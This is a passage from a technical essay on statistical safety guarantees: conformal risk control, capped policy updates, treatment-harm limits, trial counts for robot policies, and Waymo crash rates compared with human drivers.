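Suppose a team has 100 candidate policies, each of which would harm 20 per cent of patients, and the tolerance is 10 per cent. The team tests each candidate on 50 separate cases and, to be cautious, adds one extra failed case to the results. A candidate passes with up to 4 failures, since 5 in 51 is just under 10 per cent. If none passes, the hospital keeps its current policy, which we assume for simplicity harms nobody.

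Any one candidate has just under a 2 per cent chance of passing, which requires 4 failures or fewer in 50. With 4 failures, the exact 95 per cent interval for its failure rate runs from 2 to 19 per cent, which misses the true rate of 20 per cent. This happens so rarely that, for a candidate named in advance, the interval still contains the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time. But among 100 candidates, there is an 85 per cent chance that at least one passes. The team releases a candidate that passed, so the interval for the released candidate always misses the true rate.

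Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, give a formula for the expected failure rate of such a procedure:

expected failure rate = p × (1 − (1 − q)ᵐ),

where p is the true failure rate of each candidate, q is the chance that a given candidate passes, and m is the number of candidates. Here it gives 0.4 per cent for one candidate, 6 per cent for 20 and 17 per cent for 100, well over the tolerance. More data would help a great deal. With 200 cases per candidate, q drops to about 1 in 20,000, and even 100 candidates do almost no harm.

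Someone who picks the best of many estimates tends to pick one with a large error in its favour, which decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. Testing the chosen candidate on a fresh test set would solve the problem, but it uses up data. Prinster and colleagues instead include the choice of policy in the calibration.

### A cap on the ratio

Nobody knows in advance how patients will respond to an action, but the hospital knows exactly how likely each policy is to take it. Prinster and colleagues take the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the safe one and cap it at a number β. The capped probabilities no longer add up to 1, so they rescale them:

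capped policy = min(new policy, β × safe policy) / ψ,

where ψ is the sum of the capped probabilities over all actions. When β is very small, the cap applies to every action and rescaling gives back the safe policy. When β is very large, it applies to none, and the result is the new policy.

To choose β, the algorithm starts at the safe end and tries larger and larger values. For each one, it reweights the safe policy's records as if the capped policy had produced them. It then adds an imaginary next case with the worst possible loss and the largest weight any action could have, and computes the weighted average loss. It stops at the first value of β for which this average exceeds the tolerance and uses the value before it, even if some larger value would appear safe.

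Suppose a hospital can give a blood-pressure drug in a low, medium or high dose. For one type of patient, the safe policy gives these doses 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, and the new policy 10, 30 and 60 per cent. The loss is 1 if the patient becomes dizzy and 0 otherwise, and the tolerance is 15 per cent. The hospital has records of 100 such patients under the safe policy. One of the 60 on the low dose became dizzy, as did two of the 30 on the medium dose and two of the 10 on the high dose.

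At β = 2, each dose's probability is first capped at twice its probability under the safe policy, so the caps are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The new policy gives the doses probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so only the last is reduced, to 0.2. The three values then add up to 0.6, and dividing each by 0.6 gives final probabilities of about 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33.

Each record's weight is the new policy's probability of choosing the dose given, divided by the safe policy's probability of choosing it. The weight is 0.28 for a low dose, 1.67 for a medium dose and 3.33 for a high dose. The 100 weights add up to 100, and those of the five dizzy patients add up to 10.28. The calculation adds an imaginary next patient, who is assumed to be dizzy and to have the largest weight, 3.33. The adjusted risk is therefore (10.28 + 3.33) / 103.33, or 13.2 per cent.

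| β | Low dose | Medium dose | High dose | Adjusted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (safe policy) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 17% | 8.7% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 17% | 50% | 33% | 13.2% |
| 3 | 14% | 43% | 43% | 15.3% |
| 6 (new policy) | 10% | 30% | 60% | 19.0% |

The search stops at 3, so the hospital uses β = 2. Without the imaginary patient, even the full new policy would have passed, at 14.2 per cent. But 12 of those 14 points come from two dizzy patients on the high dose, so the extra caution seems reasonable.

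To apply the capped policy, the hospital can draw doses from the new policy, accepting every low or medium dose and one high dose in three, and drawing again after a rejection. Of 100 proposals, it keeps 10 low, 30 medium and 20 high doses, which matches the capped policy's mix. It could also draw from the safe policy and accept 8 per cent of low doses, half of medium doses and all high doses. This gives the same mix but accepts only 30 per cent of proposals instead of 60. At β = 0.5, the hospital would accept 30 per cent of proposals from the new policy and 60 per cent from the safe one.

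Sampling in this way does not require computing ψ. This makes little difference with three doses but is important for a model that designs proteins, because ψ is then a sum over more sequences than anyone could list.

### When more caution can mean more loss

As β rises in the table, the medium dose's share goes from 30 per cent to 60 and back to 30. If the medium dose were the one that made people dizzy, the risk of dizziness would also rise and then fall, and the standard theory does not cover that case.

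The standard theory is conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and co-authors published in 2024. It extends conformal prediction from missed outcomes to any bounded loss that can only fall as a setting becomes more cautious. Given n calibration cases, a maximum loss B and a tolerance α, it picks the boldest setting for which

(sum of the n losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. Risk-controlling prediction sets, by contrast, keep the loss below a limit with high probability over the calibration data.

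As with conformal prediction, the proof first assumes that the next case's loss is known. If the rule used all n + 1 real losses, their average at the chosen setting would be at most α, and so would the expected loss on the next case. Using B for the unknown loss can only make the chosen setting more cautious, and a more cautious setting cannot increase the loss. Angelopoulos (2026) writes in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that the method "can fail arbitrarily badly" if this last condition does not hold.

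Prinster and colleagues give a small example of the failure. With a tolerance of 0.4 and a maximum loss of 0.6, it looks like this:

| Case | Setting 1 (boldest) | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The average loss over the three cases is within the tolerance at every setting. Now suppose two of the cases are calibration data and the third is the new case. The rule allows a setting if the two calibration losses add up to no more than 0.6. If X is the new case, the rule allows setting 1, where X has a loss of 0.6. If Y is the new case, the rule excludes setting 1 but allows setting 2, where Y has a loss of 0.6. If Z is the new case, the rule picks setting 3, where Z has a loss of 0.6. The new case always has the maximum loss, because leaving it out of the calibration data makes its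 worst setting look acceptable.

Searching from the safe end leads to the same three choices, so it does not help here. The missing property is stability, which means that the chosen setting should not depend much on any single case. Prinster and colleagues proved that their safe-end search keeps the expected loss below α + K × ε, where K is the fastest rate at which a loss can change with the setting, and ε is the expected change in the chosen setting when one calibration case replaces another. Angelopoulos proved a related result at about the same time, based on how much the risk changes when one case is added or removed. His theorem also allows several settings at once.

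The bound of Aldirawi and colleagues does not require stability, but it depends on the number of settings. For a loss between 0 and 1, with 100 settings and 1,000 independent cases, the expected loss can exceed the tolerance by up to 0.056. With 10,000 cases, it can exceed it by up to 0.018. To guarantee an expected loss of at most 0.1 with 1,000 cases, a user would therefore have to set the tolerance to 0.044. They also show that no bound for this selection rule can shrink at a faster rate.

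### The theorem for policies

K is a fact about the world that the user usually doesn't know. The cap avoids this difficulty because β changes the policy and leaves the loss from each action alone. Multiplying β by 1.1 can never multiply or divide any action's probability by more than 1.1, whatever the actions do to patients. Prinster and colleagues use this to prove that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

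where ε is now the expected relative change in β when one calibration record replaces another.

The last term matters because β can be quite unstable. If one of the two dizzy patients on the high dose had felt fine, the adjusted risk of the full new policy would have been 13.4 per cent, and the search would have continued to β = 6, three times the value it chose. If one replacement in 20 caused a jump like that and the others changed nothing, ε would be 0.1, and the guarantee would rise from 15 per cent to 23.5 per cent. A single record would matter less with more than ten patients on the high dose.

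The theorem also assumes exact weights, which are easy to compute in the dosing example because all the records come from one policy and there are only three actions. After several rounds, the records come from a series of policies, each of which depended on earlier results. Computing the exact weights then requires summing over every order in which the records could have arrived, and 20 records have more than two quintillion orders. Prinster and colleagues instead treat the old records as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies. They also estimate the largest possible weight from a sample of proposals, which may not include the action with the largest weight. The theorem does not cover these approximations, so the evidence for the method in later rounds comes from experiments.

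### False claims, noisy data and impossible sequences

The experiment closest to a safety problem used medical questions and tested the safe-end search without the cap on policies. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older language model, had answered several thousand questions, and GPT-4o had split the answers into single claims. The filter keeps only claims whose confidence score is above a threshold, and the loss is the share of kept claims that are false. This loss can increase as the threshold rises. For example, if the claim with the highest score is false and the other two are true, a threshold that keeps all three gives a loss of one third, and a threshold that keeps only the highest-scoring claim gives a loss of 1.

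Prinster and colleagues tried 20 tolerances from 0.5 to 10 per cent, each on 25 random splits of the data. The average share of false claims stayed at or below the tolerance at every tolerance tested. The filter also kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more. One method replaces each answer's loss with the worst loss at any stricter threshold, which restores monotonicity but is very cautious. The other, Learn Then Test, gives a high-probability guarantee, so it has to be stricter. One weakness is that GPT-3.5-Turbo also decided which claims were true, by comparing them with reference answers, some of which a language model had written. The guarantee therefore applies to agreement with that checker, and a hospital would want doctors to label the calibration claims.

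The second experiment used the cap in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which data points to have labelled next. It tends to choose unusual points, because its model is least certain about them. Prinster and colleagues marked many unusual points as infeasible and set a tolerance of 20 per cent for infeasible choices. The data sets described a robot arm, the noise from aircraft wing sections, and Americans' use of medical care. The algorithm started with 48 labelled points, about ten of them for calibration, and chose ten more. The rate of infeasible choices stayed at the tolerance while the model's prediction error fell. In some cases, the error was lower than without the cap.

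In the third experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a synthetic task that imitates protein design. Certain pairs of neighbouring symbols made a sequence infeasible, like a protein that no cell can produce. After each round, the researchers trained the model further on its scored proposals, using a method known to produce many infeasible sequences. Without control, more than 80 per cent of proposals were soon infeasible. With control, the infeasible share followed the tolerance, and scores still improved each round. Tolerances above 60 per cent gave slightly better results than no control.

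The likely reason is that an infeasible sequence gets no useful score, so the test is wasted. If the number of infeasible proposals falls from 80 in 100 to 60, the model learns from 40 results instead of 20, and this gain outweighs the drawback of somewhat more cautious proposals. In the active learning experiment, the researchers made the labels of infeasible points noisier, which would have a similar effect.

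These results depend on the unsafe actions being uninformative, so they don't show that safety generally comes without a trade-off. A doctor can learn a lot from a dose that makes a patient faint, for example. A tolerance of 60 per cent would also be unacceptable in a hospital. It makes sense for sequences because a failure only wastes a test.

A supplementary experiment tested a standard optimiser that learns the constraints as it goes, with and without the cap, on a synthetic two-dimensional problem with a tolerance of 40 per cent. Without the cap, the optimiser exceeded that tolerance at all three levels of randomness the researchers tried. Adding the cap kept it well below the tolerance, and the solutions it found were about as good or slightly better. Without the cap, a user would have had to find a suitable level of randomness by trial and error, causing real failures in the process.

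### What has to be true already

The method needs a safe policy whose true average loss is within the tolerance. A user who knows little can set a loose tolerance, so Prinster and colleagues argue that this requirement is mild, but the guarantee is then equally loose. The user can check the safe policy's adjusted risk on the calibration records, though the check is noisy. With 100 records and a tolerance of 15 per cent, a policy that makes 20 per cent of patients dizzy would pass about 8 per cent of the time.

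The safe policy also has to vary its actions somewhat, because the method can shift the balance among actions that people already take occasionally but can't introduce a new one. If the safe policy never gives a certain drug, then β times the drug's probability is zero for every β, so the capped policy never gives it either.

The user must be able to compute both policies' probabilities. This is possible for a language model, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its symbols. A hospital whose safe policy is its doctors' current practice can't compute the doctors' probabilities and would have to estimate them, and errors in those estimates undermine the guarantee, as they do in off-policy prediction.

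The theorem also assumes that the mix of patients stays the same, because reweighting by actions does not correct for changes in that mix. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for such changes and recalibrating when they occur.

Like marginal coverage, the guarantee holds on average over new cases and calibration sets, so some patients, or everyone after an unlucky calibration, may face a much higher risk. The safety test in the insulin study limits the probability of releasing a bad policy, which is closer to what a safety board wants. But that test would reject a policy that is unsafe at full strength, while the cap can make part of that policy usable.

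### Harm compared with no treatment

The cap limits how often bad outcomes occur, whatever their cause. A patient who becomes dizzy counts as a loss even if she would have been dizzy without the drug. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) instead controls the probability that the next person receives a treatment and does worse than they would have without it. The paper considers one treatment and an outcome that is either good or bad. Treating everyone can improve the average outcome while harming many people, for example if the treatment turns a bad outcome into a good one for 60 per cent of people and does the opposite for the other 40 per cent.

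Nobody can see how the same person would do both with and without treatment. A treated person with a bad outcome may have been harmed by treatment, or might have done badly without it too. An untreated person with a good outcome might have been harmed by treatment. Jin and Egami count both as possible harms, which overstates the true number. To reduce the overstatement, they use whichever group gives the tighter limit for each type of person. If 90 per cent of a certain type do well with treatment and 70 per cent do well without it, treatment can harm at most 10 per cent of that type, because only 10 per cent of the treated group do badly.

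A model, which need not be accurate, ranks people by how promising and safe treatment looks for them. For each new person, the method counts the calibration records that rank at least as high and are possible harms, adds 1, and divides by the total number of calibration records plus 1. It treats the person if the result is no greater than the tolerance. With 199 calibration records and a tolerance of 5 per cent, it treats a person if there are at most nine such possible harms.

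If the data come from a randomised experiment and the new person comes from the same population, the harm rate is no higher than the tolerance, whatever the sample size, and the bound has no stability term. The guarantee for observational data holds only as the sample grows. It also requires no unmeasured confounding and a correct model of either who got treated or the outcomes. In simulations with a tolerance of 10 per cent, the method's harm rate stayed within the tolerance, whereas those of three alternatives far exceeded it. In another simulation with both models deliberately wrong, the harm rate moderately exceeded its 5 per cent tolerance.

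Jin and Egami applied the method to an experiment in which people who believed a conspiracy theory talked with ChatGPT. The treated group had a conversation meant to change their minds about it, and the control group had a neutral one. A good outcome was a belief score below 50 out of 100 after the conversation. The tolerance was 2.5 per cent, and the test set had 667 people.

| Who gets the persuasive conversation | People treated | Estimated limit on harm rate | Estimated share with a good outcome |
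|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| 2.5% of people at random | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Conformal policy, aiming for good outcomes | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Conformal policy, aiming to treat many people | 615 | 2.1% | 25.0% |
| Everybody | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |

The safety constraint reduced a 17-point benefit by two percentage points, which seems acceptable. The evidence that treating everybody breaks the limit is weaker than Jin and Egami suggest. The 3.9 per cent figure estimates an upper bound on the harm, so the real rate may be under 2.5 per cent. The estimate also has a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

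As with the declarations of benefit in the study of students' attitudes, the limit applies to the number harmed as a share of everyone, not of those treated. That is not a concern here, because the method treats more than 90 per cent of people and, by the paper's estimates, at most about 3 per cent of those treated are harmed. If the treatment were more dangerous and few people received it, a hospital should also check the rate of harm among those treated.

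The two methods suit different decisions. A hospital with a completed randomised trial of one treatment can use Jin and Egami's method to decide who should get it. A team that keeps updating a policy with many possible actions has no such trial for each version, but it can use the cap on β to decide how much of the latest update to apply.

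## Robot arms and driverless cars judged by counted trials

So far, most of the evidence about a new policy has come from records of an older one. A laboratory with a robot arm can run the new policy itself and count its failures, so it does not need importance weights. The main remaining question is how low a failure rate a given count can prove.

The exact answer is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which gave 5.8 per cent for 50 patients without a faint. If p is the true failure rate, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 becomes about 4.7 with one failure and 6.3 with two.

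*CORE-RL* (2026) applies the bound to policies whose inner workings are unknown. It notes that the bound holds for any number of trials and any true failure rate, but only if the trials are independent and come from the same distribution, so its protocol draws a new starting state and new random disturbances for every run.

### How many trials laboratories run

| Independent trials | Bound on failure rate after no failures | Bound after one failure | Margin around a 50% success rate |
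|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% | 26 points |
| 20 | 14% | 22% | 20 points |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 10 points |
| 356 | 0.8% | 1.3% | 5 points |

The bounds are one-sided with 95 per cent confidence. The last column is half the width of the two-sided Wilson interval, which approximates the exact interval well.

Most experiments belong in the top two rows. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on robot hands. Of the 89 that used a real robot, 19 did not report the number of trials. Among the papers that gave a count for each task or condition, the most common number was 10. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives two-sided intervals for ten trials. Ten successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72 per cent, and eight successes with any rate from 49 to 94 per cent.

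Comparing two policies takes more trials than judging one, because both success rates are uncertain. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, calculate that it takes about 356 trials of each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one. With 20 trials of each, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

It helps to match the trials, so that both policies start from the same arrangement of objects. Only the pairs in which one policy succeeds and the other fails then count towards deciding which is better. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference in success rate if the policies disagree in 30 per cent of pairs. The better policy would then win about 14 pairs and lose about 3. The 30 per cent is a guess, because robotics papers do not report how often policies disagree.

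*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports a larger experiment, in which a team at the Toyota Research Institute ran 1,800 real trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. The team randomized the order of the trials and did not tell the operators which policy was running. Across the familiar tasks combined, a policy trained first on many tasks and then on the task at hand clearly beat policies trained on one task alone. But on the three individual tasks tested under normal conditions, the advantage was significant in only two, with 50 trials per policy.

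The trials counted must also be independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) describes an industrial benchmark in which a robot does a series of jobs without anyone resetting the scene, so a part dropped in one job can spoil the next. The independent unit is therefore the whole run. If a laboratory does 10 runs of 20 jobs each, and outcomes within a run have a correlation of 0.3, the 200 jobs provide about as much information as 30 independent ones.

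### Stopping early

An ordinary significance test produces too many false winners if a laboratory short of robot time checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as one policy is clearly ahead. Ten checks during an experiment, each at the 5 per cent level, give about a 19 per cent chance of declaring a winner between two equally good policies.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, offer a test that allows checking after every trial. It works like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the new policy is better. Each round runs both policies once, scores them between 0 and 1, and multiplies the stake by

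1 + ξ × (new score − old score),

where ξ is the share of the stake that is at risk. The method may adjust ξ between rounds using earlier results only. If the new policy is no better, the stake cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The laboratory can therefore stop whenever it reaches 20 and still have at most a 5 per cent chance of a false claim.

With ξ fixed at 0.5 and scores of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a round multiplies the stake by 1.5 if only the new policy succeeds (a win), halves it if only the old policy succeeds (a loss), and leaves it unchanged if they tie. Eight wins without a loss are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6, but one loss raises the number of wins needed to ten.

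Scoring partial progress shortens the test further. If both policies fail, but one completes 90 per cent of the task and the other 40 per cent, the trial adds no evidence to a pass-or-fail test but multiplies the stake by 1.25 in a test that uses progress scores. Snyder and colleagues report that, at best, this method needs 70 per cent fewer trials than tests with a fixed sample and 50 per cent fewer than sequential tests of success alone. Abuelsamen puts the reduction at about 45 per cent and mentions a difference that took 80 trials to establish from successes and 18 from progress scores.

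For safety, though, partial credit can reward the wrong policy. An arm that carries a glass nine tenths of the way every time and then drops it would score 0.9, higher than one that delivers four glasses in five and stands still the fifth time. A team that cares about dropped glasses has to score them as failures, however far the arm got. The test also only compares policies, so the better one may still be dangerous.

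### Many simulated runs and a few real ones

Simulated trials are easy to run, but their results can be badly wrong. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials but 47 of 50 trials on the real arm. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) proposes SureSim, which uses a simulator without assuming it is accurate. SureSim uses the same idea as DR-PPI, the estimate that added simulated patients to hospital records, but its real data are new trials of the policy itself.

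The laboratory simulates, say, 1,000 random arrangements of objects, and the policy succeeds in 80 per cent of them. The laboratory then picks 60 of the arrangements at random and sets them up on a real table. The arm succeeds in 42 of the 60, or 70 per cent, compared with 51, or 85 per cent, in simulation. The simulated rate for these 60 was 15 points too high, so the laboratory subtracts 15 from the overall 80 and estimates a real success rate of 65 per cent. This is lower than the 70 per cent measured on the table because the 60 arrangements seem to have been a little easier than average, given the policy's higher success rate on them in simulation.

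The number of real trials this saves depends on how often the simulated and real outcomes match for the same arrangement. If both success rates are 50 per cent and the outcomes match in 80 per cent of arrangements, the differences between them have a variance of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the real outcomes alone. With plenty of simulated trials, the laboratory then needs about a fifth fewer real ones. At 75 per cent agreement there is no saving, and below that using the simulator widens the interval.

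Simulation saved Badithela and colleagues 20 to 25 per cent of hardware trials when they tested two policies, one trained for a single task and a general-purpose one adapted to several. They also describe a case where the simulator was too far from reality to help at all. The interval is valid whether or not the simulator helps, for any sample size, as long as the arrangements are random draws from the situations the robot will meet. A cautious version of the method reserves a quarter of the permitted error for an interval computed from the real trials alone.

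### A task nobody has tried

A household robot will eventually be given a task that nobody has tested it on. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that a policy performs below a required level on a new task. Uncertainty arises both because the laboratory has seen only some of the possible tasks and because it estimates the success rate on each of those from a limited number of runs.

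Their small demonstration used 250 tasks with 1,000 runs each, at 99 per cent confidence. A simple calculation, cruder than their theorem, gives a guarantee for these numbers by splitting the permitted 1 per cent error in half. The first half is divided among the 250 tasks to set a lower bound on each success rate, so a task with 950 successes in 1,000 runs gets a bound of just under 92 per cent. The second half covers the inference from these tasks to new ones. If all 250 bounds are above the required level, at most 2.1 per cent of new tasks fall below it.

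More runs per task would bring the 92 closer to 95 but would hardly change the 2.1 per cent, which depends on the number of tasks. Even a million runs of one task would provide almost no information about the next. The new task must also come from the same distribution as the tested ones, an assumption that is hard to defend if engineers picked the test tasks by hand.

### 275 million miles without a death

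The best-known use of the rule of three concerns driverless cars. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked how far the cars would have to drive to prove that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile is a trial, the failure probability is 0.0000000109, and dividing 3 by it gives a requirement of about 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Proving that a system meets an aviation-style limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would take three billion hours without such a failure.

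Estimating the death rate takes even more miles than bounding it. The margin of error on a count of k events is roughly 1.96/√k of the count, so a margin of 20 per cent requires 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' death rate.

Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly the RAND distance, but the RAND calculation also requires zero deaths, and Waymo's safety page does not count deaths separately from serious injuries. Waymo says there are too few miles for a meaningful test.

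The clean distance required also depends on what is counted and where. The RAND figure covers deaths on all American roads. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study, counted vehicles in fatal crashes on the surface streets of four urban areas where Waymo operates. For human drivers, it found about 2.2 such vehicles per 100 million miles, which reduces the clean distance to 136 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, so a count of zero or one for Waymo would be significantly low. This comparison is rough because Waymo's mix of streets differs from the average, but it suggests that a test on deaths is no longer far off.

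### Waymo's crashes by severity

For less severe crashes, the counts are large enough to use. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The 95 per cent intervals come from the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its rates. This method is equivalent to the binomial calculation when there are very many trials and failures are rare. The intervals treat the human benchmark as exact.

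| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% (85 to 99) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79 to 85) |

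All three intervals are far from zero, and they narrow as the theory predicts. At 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* reported 91 per cent fewer airbag crashes at intersections, with an interval from 76 to 98 per cent. The latest counts are 12 crashes where human drivers would have had 241, which gives an interval of about 91 to 97 per cent.

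The human crash rates are the less reliable part of the comparison. Waymo takes police-reported crashes and traffic estimates from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and counts the vehicles involved rather than the crashes. Counting vehicles matters because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human population, while a robotaxi's collision usually involves only one from the fleet. Waymo then weights the human rates toward the areas where its cars drive most.

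For injury crashes, it also corrects for the 32 per cent that people never report to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

The weighting by area has a larger effect. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found a human rate of 1.27. Unreported crashes explain a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from comparing the dense streets where robotaxis drive with an entire urban area. The benchmark's statistical error is tiny because it draws on billions of human miles, but no confidence interval includes the effect of choosing which area to compare.

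### What outsiders found

Teoh and colleagues avoided the correction for unreported crashes. They read the reports that companies must file with the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. Of 736 crashes, 22 per cent met that standard. Waymo's cars, operating without a human driver, had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of Waymo's crash rate to the human rate was 0.25 to 0.40.

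The mix of cities did not distort the total. Waymo did half its driving in Phoenix, where human drivers crash more often than in San Francisco, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city still gives a reduction of 67 per cent.

The results were less clear for categories with few crashes. Three crashes with cyclists gave a rate ratio of 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, which is compatible with a large improvement or a large deterioration. Waymo later counted 9 injury crashes with cyclists against 65 expected, which shows an improvement if one accepts its benchmark. The count of head-on crashes that set off an airbag, 9 against 13 expected, is still inconclusive.

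Injury counts also make an empty car look safer than it is, because it has no occupants to injure. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 cars were empty, and 81 per cent of their crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent for occupied cars. Airbag counts avoid this problem and show a similar reduction.

Neither study assigns legal fault, and not every crash is evidence of a flaw in the driving policy. The newsletter Understanding AI examined 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes, and the one most clearly Waymo's fault involved a wheel coming off.

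IIHS president David Harkey accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale. But in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), he warns that current data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, wants officials to judge the cars by data over millions of miles instead of single incidents. Federal investigators still look into single incidents, including one in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school and caused minor injuries. The approaches are compatible because investigators can find a defect long before it shows up in a rate.

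Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that an insurers' association is asking for different data, on claims, causes and repair costs, before its members change how they price automated miles.

### What the total can hide

Waymo's total combines data from every version of its software, and an update can suddenly change the failure rate. Suppose the cars had driven 250 million miles at 0.67 injury crashes per million, and a bad release then doubled the rate for 20 million miles. The pooled rate would be 0.72, well inside the interval in the table. Waymo acknowledges the pooling and says that splitting the miles by version would leave too little data to test. At Waymo's current pace of more than 4 million miles a week, a new version would need about three and a half weeks without a serious crash to show that its serious-crash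 rate is lower than that of human drivers, and about eight months without a fatal crash to show the same for fatal crashes.

New cities raise the same difficulty as new tasks. The published results cover five cities, which are not a random sample because none of them gets much snow. Even if they were, and Waymo were safer than human drivers in all five, the exact upper bound on the share of other cities where it is no safer would be 45 per cent. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other places or other companies.

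The cars all run the same software, so their crashes may not be independent. A flooded street or a faulty map could cause several cars to crash on the same afternoon. If crashes always came in pairs, the 80 airbag crashes would provide only as much information as 40 independent ones, and the interval would be about 1.4 times as wide.

Waymo also decides where and when its cars drive, and its benchmark adjusts for location but not for time of day. In the IIHS sample, 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes. The robotaxis may do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are higher, which would make the comparison unfair to Waymo. Checking this would require mileage by hour, which nobody publishes.

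### Expanding in stages

The rule of three also shows which outcomes a new service can be judged on first. For each type of crash, the table gives the distance the service would have to drive without one to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is lower than that of human drivers. The first three human rates are Waymo's averages, and the last comes from the IIHS data.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Clean distance needed |
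|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million miles |
| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million miles |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million miles |
| Fatal crash | 0.022 | 136 million miles |

A city could use this to schedule the expansion of a driverless fleet. It might limit a company to a small fleet for the first 2 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would be in seven or eight injury crashes. If the fleet is in two or fewer, the company may add cars. If it is in 13 or more, the company has to stop, because the service is probably worse than the drivers it replaces. Otherwise, the company drives more miles with the same fleet. A company with Waymo's average rate would have about an 85 per cent chance of passing on the first try, and one no safer than human drivers would have about a 2 per cent chance. The next stage could last until the fleet has driven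 the 14 million miles needed to judge serious injuries. If officials want to check the count every month, they need a sequential rule like the one for robot arms.

Atlanta shows why the stages should follow expected crashes instead of percentages. Waymo left the city out of its comparisons until June 2026 because it had driven too few miles there. According to company figures quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes there and Waymo had none. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30 per cent chance of having none. By the end of June the expected number had risen to about 1.9, and the chance was still 15 per cent. Waymo's page lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes for both Atlanta and Los Angeles, but the data support a reduction only in Los Angeles, where human drivers would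 have had about ten.

Waymo describes its own expansion differently. It bases each release on a safety case, a structured argument with test evidence that the risk is acceptable, and uses the crash counts as a check afterwards. An outside authority could still impose such a schedule, but it would need mileage data, which federal rules do not require companies to report alongside their crashes. Cruise, a former competitor, had 41 crashes in the IIHS sample while driving without a human. It published no usable mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could not judge whether 41 was high for the distance driven.

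## Planning a vehicle's path around people

Crash rates measure a fleet's safety over millions of miles, but each car also has to leave enough room for a person walking towards the kerb. Engineers can build a predictive interval into the car's controller to help it do this. The interval becomes a region on the ground that should contain the pedestrian's future position, and the planner picks a path that avoids it.

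### From forecast to path

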